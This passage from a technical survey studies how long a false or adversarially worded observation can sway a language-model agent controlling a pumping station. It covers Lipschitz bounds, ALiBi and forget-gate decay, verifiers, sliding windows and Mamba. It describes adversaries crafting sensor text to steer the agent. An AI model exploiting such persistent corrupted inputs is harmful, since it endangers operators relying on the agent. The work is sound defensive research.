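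These results do not contradict the much higher recovery rates of Duan and colleagues, who also count an error as recovered if the agent finds another way to continue. An agent can often complete its task without restoring anything, but what it leaves behind also matters for safety. Bang and colleagues give the example of an agent that tidies a folder as requested but overwrites files the user wanted to keep.

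Trying to undo a mistake can also make things worse. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, adding explicit recovery steps lowered EvoCUA-32B's success rate from 54.9% to 51.6%, although with only two runs per setting this could be chance. The same change raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 39.4% to between 40.2% and 44.3%, depending on how much of the history the model saw. After an incomplete recovery, agents sometimes carried on as if it had worked. For example, one scrolled down to look for a font in a menu that was no longer open.

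The false reading's effect on the agent's context could be measured separately from its effect on the water levels and pumps by simulating the pumping station twice, once with the false reading and once with the true one, and stopping both runs at the same step. Pairing the agent from the false run with the station from the true run would show how much of the effect remains in the context, and the opposite pairing would show how much remains in the station. None of the experiments above does this. The separation would be imperfect, because the agent may notice that its context doesn't match the station. The comparison would work best over the first few actions, before the agent notices the mismatch and before its own actions change the station again.

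## Worst-case bounds on the influence of a past token

If 1,000 tokens have equal logits, each gets 0.1% of a head's attention. If one token's logit is 10 higher than the others, that token gets *e*<sup>10</sup>/(*e*<sup>10</sup> + 999), or 96%, regardless of its position. An influence profile can fail to show this. If a token at some position gets 96% in one text out of 10,000 and 0.1% in all the others, its average share is only 0.11%, even though an adversary who can choose the wording of a false valve reading needs only that one text.

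A worst-case bound has to start from a limit on the attention logits. If no two logits can differ by more than 2, a token among 1,000 can receive at most *e*<sup>2</sup>/(*e*<sup>2</sup> + 999), or 0.73%, of the attention, whatever its content. The spread in trained models is much larger. Xiang measured a median spread of 17 to 18 in the first three layers of Pythia-160m, which would let one token receive more than 99.99%. A bound on the token's total influence also has to cover the values, the feed-forward networks and every later layer.

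### Lipschitz constants

The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over a stated set of inputs. If a layer's constant is 5, changing its input by 0.1 changes its output by at most 0.5. The combined constant of successive layers is at most the product of their individual constants, which is 15 for two layers with constants 5 and 3.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that if inputs can be arbitrarily large, standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, meaning no fixed limit on the ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. A case with three tokens shows why. Let the tokens be the numbers −100, 0 and 100, and let the logit between two tokens be their product. The middle token's logits are all 0, so it attends to all three tokens equally and outputs their average, 0.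 If its value changes to 0.01, its logits become about −1, 0 and 1, and its output rises to about 57.5. The output has changed about 5,750 times as much as the input, and this ratio grows without limit as the values of the other two tokens move further apart.

The difficulty comes from the product of query and key, rather than from the softmax, because a small change in one can have a large effect if the other is large. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that the total variation between two sets of attention weights is at most a quarter of the largest change in the difference between any two logits, however many tokens there are. The same inequality holds for the softmax that produces the next-token probabilities, so their total variation is at most 0.01 if no difference between two vocabulary scores changes by more than 0.04.

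In a real transformer, normalisation limits the length of the vectors that enter attention. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, add that a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many inputs anyway. With bounded inputs, a Lipschitz constant exists. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for one head with a causal mask, it is at most

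$$\sqrt3\,\lVert V\rVert\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(n+1)+n}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens, *R* is the maximum length of their vectors, *V* is the value matrix, and *A* combines the query and key matrices. The double bars give the most that a matrix can lengthen a vector. For long contexts the bound grows with the square root of *n*.

This growth can occur when many positions attend to the same token. If *n* positions each give a token nearly all their attention and that token's vector changes by 1, each of their outputs also changes by about 1. Castin and colleagues measure all the outputs together as one long vector, which changes by about √*n*. The output that predicts the next token changes by only about 1, but in a deep network, later layers can also pass changes in the other outputs on to it.

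Multiplying such constants over many layers gives a bound too large to be useful. With 12 layers, the combined bound grows roughly as *n*<sup>6</sup>, so it becomes a trillion times larger as the pumping station's log grows from 300 to 30,000 tokens, even though the average effect of an early reading shrinks.

Castin and colleagues also measured the constant near particular inputs of up to 100 tokens. On ordinary text, in BERT and in an untrained GPT-2, it grew roughly as the fourth root of *n*. On inputs built to be difficult, it grew as the square root, so the bound has the right growth rate for the worst case. In trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than the square root even on ordinary text, apparently because the model's normalised vectors were larger in longer contexts.

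Another bound does not depend on the number of tokens, but it contains the factor exp(2‖*A*‖*R*²). Castin and colleagues report figures for trained GPT-2 and BERT which imply that ‖*A*‖*R*² is at least on the order of 100, so the factor is at least about 10<sup>86</sup>.

The formulas for these bounds contain the length of the context but not the position of the changed token, so the limit is the same for a valve reading from a hundred steps ago as for one that has just arrived. Some of the theory ignores order altogether. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2020) treats the context as a distribution of vectors and proves that, under suitable assumptions, attention is Lipschitz in a distance between such distributions. Castin and colleagues include order for the causal mask by giving each vector a coordinate for its position, and they get the same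 length-independent bound as without a mask.

Their formula for the derivative of attention is more useful here. It implies that a small change in an earlier token *j* changes the output at position *i* by at most

$$a_{ij}\,\lVert V\rVert\,\bigl(1+2\lVert A\rVert R^2\bigr)$$

times the size of the change, where *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention weight. If something limits the weight according to distance, it therefore limits direct influence according to distance too.

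### A bound for one ALiBi layer

ALiBi's fixed distance penalty provides such a limit. Suppose that the content part of every logit lies between −*B* and *B*, and that the head subtracts *m* for each token of distance. A token at distance *d* then has a logit of at most *B* − *md*. The current token has no penalty, so its logit is at least −*B*. Leaving all other tokens out of the softmax denominator can only make the weight look larger, so

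$$a_d\;\le\;\frac{e^{B-md}}{e^{-B}}\;=\;e^{2B-md}$$

No attention weight can exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when its right-hand side is below 1. With *B* = 5, this happens once *d* exceeds 2,560 tokens in the head with the shallowest of ALiBi's usual eight slopes (*m* = 1/256), and once *d* exceeds 20 tokens in the steepest head (*m* = 1/2).

It is possible to do better by keeping the other tokens in the denominator. Ataei gives the exact maximum for any head whose logits lie in known ranges: set the token's own logit to the top of its range and all the others to the bottom of theirs. For ALiBi this gives

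$$a_d\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+e^{md-2B}\sum_{l\ne d}e^{-ml}}$$

where the sum runs over the distances of all other tokens. The table compares the two bounds for the shallowest head, with the old token at the start of the context.

| Distance in tokens | Simple bound | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | none | 97% |
| 1,000 | none | 64% |
| 2,560 | 100% | 0.39% |
| 3,000 | 18% | 0.07% |
| 5,000 | 0.007% | 0.00003% |

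The simple bound is far too high around 2,560 tokens because it ignores the attention that goes to several hundred nearby tokens. With the exact maximum, a 30-token reading that is 3,000 tokens back can get at most about 2% of the head's attention. All the tokens at least 3,000 back can together get at most 15%, however long the log is.

This also limits the effect of replacing the reading with any other 30 tokens, so there is no need to search the 10<sup>150</sup> possible readings. Let *a* be the share of attention that the reading gets, *v* the average of its values, weighted by attention, and *v̄* the same average for all other tokens. The head's output is *av* + (1 − *a*)*v̄*, which is a distance *a*‖*v* − *v̄*‖ from *v̄*. In a single layer, replacing the reading changes *a* and *v* but not *v̄*. If no value vector is longer than *M* and the reading's share never exceeds 2%, every output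 is within 2 × 0.02 × *M* of *v̄*, so the outputs for any two readings differ by at most 8% of *M*.

The result depends heavily on *B*, which must hold for every text the agent could receive. A value measured on ordinary logs is not enough, because an adversary would look for tokens that exceed it. The safe choice is the largest logit that vectors of the permitted length could produce. If an ALiBi model resembled the GPT-2 and BERT layers that Castin and colleagues examined, this would be 100 or more, and the simple bound for the head with the shallowest slope would give no useful limit for the first 51,200 tokens.

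RoPE has no fixed penalty, so the same argument gives no bound that decays with distance. Only the dilution lemma still applies, and its bound depends on the length of the context.

### Counting paths through several layers

In a deep model, the bound also has to cover relay. The following argument is a sketch and leaves several steps unproved.

Suppose a change at the old token reaches the last position in *r* hops through attention, and passes through the residual connection in the other layers. In a model with *L* layers, there are $\binom{L}{r}$ ways to choose the layers with hops. The hops have to cover *d* tokens between them, and there are $\binom{d+r-1}{r-1}$ ways to divide up the distance if some may have length zero. By the simple bound, a hop of length *x* carries at most *e*<sup>2*B*−*mx*</sup>, so all *r* hops together carry at most *e*<sup>2*Br*−*md*</sup>. Let *G* be the most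 by which everything else in a layer can enlarge a change. Adding up the paths gives

$$\text{influence at distance } d\;\lesssim\;G^{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\binom{L}{r}\binom{d+r-1}{r-1}\,e^{2Br-md}$$

Influence here means how far the last position's vector moves per unit of change at the past token. The limits on each hop do not depend on the text, unlike the attention weights in Lee and Clark's bound.

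The number of paths grows only as a power of the distance, while the last factor shrinks exponentially, so the bound eventually goes to zero. For 12 layers with *B* = 5, *m* = 1/256 and *G* = 1, it first falls below 1 at about 57,000 tokens, or 190 steps of the pumping station's log. A path can cover 2,560 tokens in each layer before the simple bound limits it, which accounts for 30,720 of those tokens. The remaining 26,000 or so come from the large number of paths.

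By contrast, under the simple assumptions of Section 3, influence in an ALiBi model travels back only about 200 tokens on average. The two results differ partly because one describes the average case and the other the worst case, and partly because the worst-case bound is loose. The sketch lets every path carry its maximum weight at once, even though the weights at each position must sum to one.

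Raising *G* from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound by a trillion, but the exponential decay cancels this increase within about 7,500 more tokens. The harder task is to prove any finite value for *G*. A complete proof would need Xiang's assumption that vectors never come close to zero just before normalisation, or a way around it. It would also have to handle several heads per layer and the effect of a changed query on all the weights at its position.

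### Verifying particular networks

Verifiers can give much tighter bounds than a Lipschitz constant because they consider only one input and a set of permitted changes to it, rather than every input of a given size. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) presented the first verification algorithm for transformers, which uses linear relaxation.

Linear relaxation replaces each nonlinear operation with two linear functions, one never below it and one never above it. For example, if a query entry *x* and a key entry *y* are both between 1 and 2, then (*x* − 1)(*y* − 2) can't be positive, so *xy* is at most 2*x* + *y* − 2. At *x* = *y* = 1.5, the product is 2.25 and the upper bound is 2.5. The verifier carries such bounds through all layers to get a lower limit on the correct answer's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. If the limit is above zero, no permitted change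 can alter the answer. If it's below zero, the result is inconclusive, because either the model is fragile or the bounds are too loose.

Attention is harder to bound than a feed-forward layer because it multiplies two quantities that can both change with the input. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) gives tighter bounds on softmax, which allowed considerably more inputs to be certified as robust for small networks that classify handwritten digits.

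Zonotopes better capture how quantities change together. A zonotope describes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each between −1 and 1. If two numbers both equal 3 + *ε*, their difference is exactly zero, whereas a method that stores only their ranges, 2 to 4, would allow any difference from −2 to 2. But multiplying two such expressions produces products of symbols, which the format can't represent, so the verifier has to bound them using new symbols. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes a verifier that reduces the number of symbols to save time and uses the constraint that softmax weights sum to one to improve precision.

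Ataei attributes part of the looseness of these methods to bounding one operation at a time, which assumes the worst case for each operation even when no single input is the worst for all of them. LayerNorm, which computes the variance of a vector's entries, is an extreme case. If the whole vector can move by at most a fixed distance, the entries can't all move that far at once, but bounding each entry separately allows them to. In GPT-2 small, where vectors have 768 entries, this overestimates the quadratic part of the change in variance by a factor of at least 767.

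Better algorithms can recover some of this, but not all. Ataei proved that finding the exact worst case for one head is NP-hard even with only two tokens, so probably no efficient method always succeeds. In the proof, the query and a key both vary, each entry within its own range. When the logit between them can move by an amount between 1.12 and 2, no efficient algorithm can always estimate the worst case to within 0.5% of the output's range, unless P = NP. The problem is easy if the query is fixed, but in an agent, the current query is independent of an old reading only in the first layer. In later layers, the reading may already have affected the query through attention.

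Ataei's method bounds the attention weights and the values jointly. On the heads of GPT-2 small, with prompts of 19 to 22 tokens, its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN, a leading linear method. The main computation took a median of 22 seconds for a head attending to 5 tokens and 382 seconds for one attending to 13. A cruder method, which gives looser bounds, handled a million tokens for a single head in 1.4 seconds once the ranges of the logits and values were known.

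Whole networks are harder to bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes transformer verification as at a very early stage, and the transformers in the field's annual competition are small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists two vision transformers, with two and three layers and three heads per layer. They divide small photographs into 4 and 16 patches, which serve as tokens, and classify about 60% of the photographs correctly. The benchmark's organisers deliberately made the models shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler kind of normalisation. Verifiers have 100 seconds to prove that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range leaves the classification unchanged.

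Parameter count alone does not keep these models small. The same competition includes a different type of image network with 138 million parameters, although some of its tasks change only a single pixel. The best verifiers overall combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound, which splits a difficult set of inputs into smaller ones and bounds each separately. Researchers are also starting on larger language models, and Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal for verifying large GPT models. But 16 image patches, or a single head reading 13 tokens, is still far from an agent with dozens of layers and a log of 30,000 tokens.

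### Small changes and replaced text

Most of these verifiers consider small numerical changes, such as the noise a camera adds to every pixel. Replacing text is a much larger change, because the distance between two words' vectors is usually comparable to the length of the vectors.

In Ataei's measurements, when every vector that a GPT-2 head reads could change by 1% of its length, the guaranteed range for at least one attention weight spanned a factor of about 14 in the median case. The median gap between the certificate and the best attack was 13.5% of the output's range. When the vectors could change by only 0.1%, the median gap was below 1% of that range, but a certificate for changes this small does not bound the effect of a false sensor reading.

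A certificate also needs a bound that holds for atypical text. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) proves that the effect of the instruction in a prompt generally shrinks exponentially as the number of worked examples grows. The proof assumes that a hidden task generates the examples, and the result has an exception for prompts that repeat different wrong instructions among the examples. Input from a faulty sensor or an adversary may not fit that assumption, so the result is not enough for a certificate.

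One way to cover replaced text is to list the permitted replacements. Suppose that any of 100,000 vocabulary items can stand at each of the reading's 30 positions. Ataei shows how to find the exact worst case for a head without trying all combinations. To ask whether one component of the head's output can exceed some number λ, write *s<sub>j</sub>* for a token's logit and *h<sub>j</sub>* for that component of its value, and check whether

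$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)$$

can be positive. Each position contributes its own term, so one can choose the best item for each position separately and then search for the λ at which the largest possible sum is zero. With a fixed query, this takes 3 million candidates instead of 10<sup>150</sup> readings.

It works only in the first layer, where each token's key and value depend on that token alone. From the second layer on, the vector at the reading's last token also depends on the 29 tokens before it, so the number of possible vectors there is again astronomical. The vectors at later positions also contain some information from the reading.

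Another way is to draw a box around the vectors of all permitted replacements and verify everything inside it. The box also contains vectors that no text produces, which can make the bounds very loose. One benchmark in the competition, safeNLP, applies the idea to whole sentences. It converts generated variants of a sentence into lists of 30 numbers and draws the smallest box that contains them. The verifier must then prove that a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The proof does not cover the language model that converts sentences into numbers, and a new paraphrase can fall outside the box.

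The ALiBi bound avoids both problems by allowing any vectors of the permitted length at the corrupted positions, so it holds for any wording. However, *B* has to be the guaranteed limit on the logits. If that limit is 100 instead of 5, the 12-layer sketch gives no useful bound until about 650,000 tokens, or more than 2,000 steps, after the false reading.

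## Architectures that limit how far back influence reaches

A useful limit on an old token's influence is hard to prove unless the model was designed to have one. A designer can build the limit into the model or the program around it. Some designs cut influence off completely beyond a certain distance, and others make it decay at a known rate. But these limits also reduce or remove the influence of old facts that the agent still needs.

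### Two kinds of window

Suppose the program shows the model only the last 14 steps of the pumping station's log, about 4,200 tokens, and the model processes them from scratch at every step. A false reading then disappears from the input after exactly 14 steps, unless the agent has restated it. No query can retrieve it after that, because the reading and every vector computed from it are gone.

Now suppose that each layer lets a token attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, including itself, and that the model keeps its stored keys and values as the window moves on. The window is about the same size, but influence can travel much further. The last position can read a vector 4,095 tokens back, and that vector may already contain information from another 4,095 tokens back. With *L* layers and a window of *W* tokens, DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give the maximum distance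 as

$$L\,(W-1)$$

Mistral 7B has 32 layers with windows of 4,096 tokens, according to ZeroEntropy's *Sliding-Window Attention*. The limit is therefore 131,040 tokens, or about 437 steps of the log, which is 31 times the limit with the recomputed window. A reading farther back than that has exactly zero influence through the network, regardless of the text or the size of the logits. Many programs also keep the first few tokens as attention sinks. The limit still holds for later readings, because the first tokens can't attend to them.

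A single layer with full attention removes the limit on how far back influence reaches. Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in 2026, repeats a pattern of three layers with 2,048-token windows followed by one that attends to the whole context. In that fourth layer, each token can draw directly on any earlier token still in the context.

### How far influence travels through stacked windows

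DeLise and Cromelin tested whether a model can still use information after it leaves the window. They gave five models a secret code, some filler text and a question about the code, with a cache of 512 tokens. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the models recomputed the last 512 tokens, accuracy was close to chance once the code had left the window. When they reused stored vectors instead, accuracy just after the code had become unreachable was 32% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 47% for Qwen2.5 3B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer. Deleting an old reading's keys and values therefore does not have the same effect as recomputing what came after it.

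In a harder test, an instruction specified which marker would come before the code, and the marker and code appeared later. With the code 32 to 256 tokens beyond the window, Muse Glimmer was right in 95% of trials when the gap between instruction and code was shorter than the window, and in 63% when it was at least as long. Mistral was right in 54% and 40%, respectively, and the other three models were close to chance in the longer-gap trials. Mistral and Muse Glimmer are the only two of the five whose published designs use sliding windows. Training with windows may therefore teach a model to pass information along, but the models differ in many other ways. DeLise and Cromelin also point out that a wrong answer doesn't prove the information is gone.

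None of these tests goes further than half a window past the edge, and for longer distances there is mostly theory. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* puts the effective reach at around one window, regardless of depth. A blog post, *what i've been reading* (2025), retells the derivation. If every position attends evenly to its window and there are no residual connections, influence moves back a random distance in each layer. After *L* layers, the standard deviation of the total distance is 0.29*W*√*L*, about 6,700 tokens for Mistral. This doesn't show that the reach is short, because the standard deviation measures only the spread around the average distance, which is half the maximum, or 65,520 tokens.

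The second part of the derivation adds residual connections, which carry a fraction *α* of each layer's output. It bounds influence at distance *d* by

$$C\,(1-\alpha)^{d/W}$$

With *α* = 0.9, this falls to 1% of *C* at two windows. However, *C* must depend on depth, because a deeper model has more ways to choose the layers in which influence moves. If we count all of these ways for 32 layers, with even attention and *α* = 0.9, influence travels back about 6,550 tokens on average, or 22 steps, and 31% of it comes from more than two windows away. Doubling the number of layers doubles the average distance. Real heads often attend more to nearby tokens, which would shorten the average distance.

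It is still plausible that the typical reach is far below the maximum. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) notes that models find it harder to learn to use distant context through several hops, and *CItruS* (2024) suggests that some information may vanish after only a few windows. Even so, a certificate would have to use 437 steps.

Wu and colleagues proved a version of their collapse theorem for sliding windows. Let *N* be the length of the context, *w* the window, and *k* the number of hops needed to cross the context, (*N* − 1)/(*w* − 1) rounded up. Then the share of token *j* after *t* layers is at most

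$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon^{k}\bigr)^{t/(2k)}$$

As layers are added to a model with a fixed context length, influence still collapses onto the first token. A smaller window makes *k* larger, which slows the collapse but doesn't stop it. With a 30,000-token log and a window of 4,096, *k* is 8. An agent differs from the theorem's setting because its context grows while its number of layers stays fixed. Once the log is longer than 131,040 tokens, the first token can no longer influence the last position in a model like Mistral, unless the program keeps it as a sink.

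### Forget gates

Instead of a sharp cut-off, a model can multiply an old token's weight by a factor that shrinks with every new token. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, let each head compute a gate between 0 and 1 from the vector *x<sub>t</sub>* at each position, using the S-shaped sigmoid function *σ*. The gates between an old token *j* and the current token *i* multiply together:

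$$f_t=\sigma(w_f\cdot x_t+b_f),\qquad F_{ij}=\prod_{l=j+1}^{i}f_l$$

Softmax attention multiplies each exponentiated logit by *F<sub>ij</sub>* before normalising. ALiBi is the special case in which every gate equals *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>, where *m* is the head's slope.

With gates of 0.99, the factor is 0.05 after one step of 300 tokens. With gates of 0.9999, it is still 0.74 after ten steps. Content can therefore almost turn off the decay, and Lin and colleagues found that the decay is fast in some heads and barely present in others. Lee and Clark observe that the decay doesn't depend on the old token. This gives some protection, because a false reading can't directly set the gates of the tokens after it. From the second layer on, however, those tokens' vectors may contain information from the reading, which can affect their gates.

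Capping the gates would restore a guarantee. If no gate could exceed *e*<sup>−1/256</sup>, about 0.996, the decay would be at least as fast as in ALiBi's shallowest head, and the same bound on attention would apply. Without a cap, the sigmoid provides only a weak limit. If its largest possible input is 5, the weight halves at least every 103 tokens, but if that input is 10, halving can take 15,000 tokens.

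A model with uncapped gates can still retrieve information from far back in a text. Lin and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on texts of 16,384 tokens and tested whether they could find a single planted fact. The Forgetting Transformer was nearly perfect up to that length, while three recurrent models, including Mamba-2, did poorly. The recurrent models' predictions also stopped improving with more context after about 10,000 tokens.

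Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, used a decay that content can't change. After softmax, they multiply the weight of a token at distance *d* by

$$B(d)=1-\left(\frac{d-E+1}{n-E}\right)^{1/(e\alpha)}$$

where *n* is the length of the context, *e* is Euler's number and *α* sets the strength. The most recent *E* tokens keep their full weight. With *α* = 2, a token halfway back keeps about 12% of its weight, and the oldest token keeps none. Because the factor comes after softmax, no logit can overcome it, so this bound on the weight needs no limit on the logits.

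In models with 14 million parameters, plain decay made predictions worse, and stronger decay made them worse still. When the last three to seven words kept their full weight, the models predicted text better than ordinary transformers and scored higher on grammar tests. The models were trained on only 10 or 100 million words, so the benefit may not carry over to large models.

### An eviction bound that covers every query

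*Dynamical Kernel Attention* (Racioppo, 2026) derives the decay from a statistical model. Each head estimates a hidden state that changes over time and treats every past token as a noisy measurement of that state. Older measurements give less information about the current state.

Two features make a guarantee possible. The weight of a past token before normalisation has a fixed maximum, however well the token matches the query. The denominator also contains a constant that stands for "no update", so the remaining tokens don't gain much weight when others fade. If no value vector is longer than *B*, deleting every token at distance *T* or more changes the head's output by at most

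$$B\,\theta(3+\theta)\,e^{-\mu T},\qquad \theta=\frac{\gamma^2}{\eta^2\,(1-e^{-\mu})}$$

Here *μ* is the head's decay rate, *η*² is the variance of the measurement noise, and *γ*² is the variance of the head's prior estimate. The model learns the two variances, but the decay rates are set in advance, so it can't switch the decay off in response to content. In Racioppo's experiments, 1/*μ* ranged from 1 to 3,162 tokens across the eight heads of each layer.

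Suppose the two variances are equal. In a head with 1/*μ* = 100, the bound falls to 1% of *B* after about 1,390 tokens, or five steps of the log. In the slowest head, this takes about 65,500 tokens, or 218 steps. As with the ALiBi layer, the bound also covers a change of wording in the first layer, so replacing "closed" with "open" changes the output by at most twice the bound.

In later layers, newer tokens may carry information from the reading, and the bound doesn't cover what they contribute. Racioppo states that it applies to each layer's attention output, not to the model's final loss. A guarantee for the whole network would need an argument about how tokens relay information from layer to layer, like the path-counting sketch for ALiBi.

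The design did not hurt performance on ordinary text. Racioppo trained models with 19 million parameters on 512-token passages from Wikipedia. The table shows the models' perplexity on longer passages.

| Model | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 27.93 | 305.69 |
| RoPE with a 512-token window | 27.93 | 25.67 |
| ALiBi | 28.63 | 25.99 |
| Dynamical Kernel Attention | 27.59 | 25.25 |

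When Racioppo discarded tokens using only the bound, the model needed 45% of its cache to match the perplexity it had with the full context. The constant in the denominator mattered most on long texts. Without it, perplexity at 4,096 tokens rose from 25.64 to 32.36. Each result comes from a single training run. Perplexity on Wikipedia is also a poor test of long-range recall, since context beyond the last 512 tokens improved perplexity by only 0.6%.

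### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba don't store past tokens at all. They compress the past into a state of fixed size and update it at every token. For one entry of the state, in simplified form, the update is

$$h_t=e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1}+b_t\,x_t$$

where *λ* is a decay rate, *x<sub>t</sub>* is the input, *b<sub>t</sub>* is its strength, and Δ<sub>*t*</sub> is a step size that the model computes from the content. What token *j* added to the state has shrunk by time *t* to a fraction

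$$\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{r=j+1}^{t}\Delta_r\Bigr)$$

This has the same form as a product of forget gates. *SEMA* (2025) writes Mamba as a kind of attention in which such factors multiply each old key, and concludes that Mamba forgets exponentially. Horbatko shows that it doesn't have to, because when the step size is zero, the state stays exactly as it was and the new token adds nothing. A model can therefore "freeze time" and preserve old information, so forgetting is exponential in the number of tokens only if something prevents this freezing. In Mamba-2, a single multiplier between 0 and 1 controls forgetting, and according to *Stuffed Mamba* (2024), the model retains everything as the multiplier approaches 1.

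If *λ* = 1 and the step size is 0.01, a reading's contribution falls to about 10<sup>−13</sup> after ten steps of the log. With a step size of 0.0001, 74% of the contribution remains. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that repeated inputs also make Mamba forget faster, so a log of similar sensor readings could have this effect.

On average, Mamba forgets quickly. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) compared it with the Pythia transformers and found that influence in Mamba fell exponentially faster with distance. Mamba's memory also has limited capacity, and *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites a theoretical upper bound on the length of text from which it can recall information. This limit does little to make Mamba forget a single false reading, since remembering whether valve 3 is open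 takes only one bit.

A worst-case bound would require a limit on how slowly the state can decay, such as a minimum step size or a maximum retention factor that holds for every input. Kimi K3 uses a form of linear attention with a decaying state in 69 of its 93 layers, but Rizwan and colleagues explain that it limits how fast this state can decay, to keep the computation stable. Even if it also limited how slowly the state can decay, the other 24 layers would still read the whole context.

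### Limits on logits and on sensitivity

Many decay bounds also need a limit on the logits, so that a strong match can't cancel the decay. Developers can normalise queries and keys to a fixed length, which limits their dot product, or replace each logit *z* with *c* tanh(*z*/*c*), which lies between −*c* and *c*. They mostly do this to keep training stable, but *Adaptive Computation Pruning for the Forgetting Transformer* (2025) uses normalised queries and keys to bound the logits and so decide which old tokens a head can skip. A program could use the same calculation during a run to check that a head gives the valve reading negligible weight. The check would cover only the gate values from that run, and only direct attention.

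Capping logits does not by itself make attention decay with distance, and it limits correct matches as much as false ones. For one token among 30,000 others to get half of a head's attention, the cap *c* must be at least 5.2. At that setting, the 30 tokens of a false reading could together get 97%.

A stricter approach guarantees a limit on the whole network's sensitivity, called a Lipschitz bound. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers this way in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They limited how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, removed layer normalisation and divided attention logits by *d* instead of √*d*, where *d* is the dimension of a query vector. They replaced each residual sum with a weighted average of the layer's input and output. The table shows how often models with 145 million parameters predicted the next token correctly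 on internet text.

| Guaranteed Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10<sup>105</sup> | 34.8% |
| 10<sup>110</sup> | 36.5% |
| 10<sup>264</sup> | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% |

The model with the bound of 10<sup>264</sup> also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. That bound is probably very loose, because the model's largest activation on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. On the easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a small model with a bound below 2 had a lower loss than a larger standard model, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the standard model may not have been well tuned.

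Their bound compares the largest change at any output position with the largest change at any input token, so it doesn't grow with context length, but it doesn't shrink with distance either. Even a bound of 10 is too weak to be useful when text is replaced. Token vectors in this model have a root-mean-square size of at most 1, so replacing a token can change its vector by up to 2, and the vocabulary scores could then change by up to 20 on the same measure. Ataei's inequality guarantees a total variation below 0.01 only if differences between scores change by no more than 0.04.

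### What a bound costs in recall

Racioppo describes the trade-off: "A bound that holds for every query is equivalent to a limit on retrieval". The same bound applies to true and false statements, so if no query can make the false reading "valve 3 closed" matter after 1,000 steps, no query can make a true note of the same age matter either.

In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance models lose when they use sliding windows they were not trained with. They kept the first four tokens visible as attention sinks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school maths problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

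| Window in tokens | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| 128 | 1.7% | 28.7% |
| 256 | 25.4% | 40.2% |
| 512 | 41.7% | 39.6% |
| Full context | 75.6% | 64.0% |

This loss can be hard to see on benchmarks that don't require long answers. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the same model's score fell only from 74.2% to 70.3% with a 64-token window. The largest losses were in recall. With a 256-token window, Llama-3.1-8B found a planted item in 92–100% of texts of about 500 tokens, depending on the version of the task, but in only 14–20% of texts of about 4,000 tokens. Training with the window might reduce these losses, but it cannot enable the model to recall a fact from beyond the maximum reach.

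For some control tasks, the limit does little harm and may even help. The water level in a well-regulated tank keeps returning to its target, so an old measurement soon carries almost no information about the present, and the agent can forget the false reading without losing anything it needs. If the correlation between the current level and a past one falls by 5% per reading, a measurement from 60 readings ago explains only about 0.2% of the variation in the current level. In Racioppo's analysis of such a system, the error of an earlier method that treated every old token as a full measurement rose as the context grew, approaching that of always guessing the average, while the error of Dynamical Kernel Attention levelled off.

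A valve's state, however, lasts until someone changes it. If a technician removed valve 3 on the first day and reported it once, that report is still true 1,000 steps later, and an agent that can't recall it might start a pump into an open pipe. Racioppo acknowledges that the method's underlying model assumes a stable process and that tokens beyond the slowest head's horizon can't be retrieved, even if they match the query closely.

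The pumping station needs both kinds of memory. One solution would be to give the agent a short, recomputed window and have the program add a list of lasting facts, such as the position of every valve, to the context at each step. The program could check the list against a second sensor or ask a person to approve changes. The window would limit how long ordinary readings affect the agent, but a false entry on the list would stay in its context until someone corrected it.

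## From a bound on influence to a guarantee for a whole trajectory

A design may limit how much an old observation can change one action, but an agent takes thousands of actions and may receive many corrupted observations. A guarantee for the whole run has to account for the sum of these effects and for feedback, because the agent's actions change what it observes later.

### Adding up the errors

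Suppose that an error in an observation *d* steps old can shift the current action by at most *k*(*d*) times the size of the error, whatever else the context contains. If several observations are wrong, we can correct them one at a time and add up the bounds for each correction. So if each of the last *n* observations is wrong by at most 1, the action shifts by at most *k*(1) + *k*(2) + … + *k*(*n*). The table shows this sum for four ways influence could fade with age.

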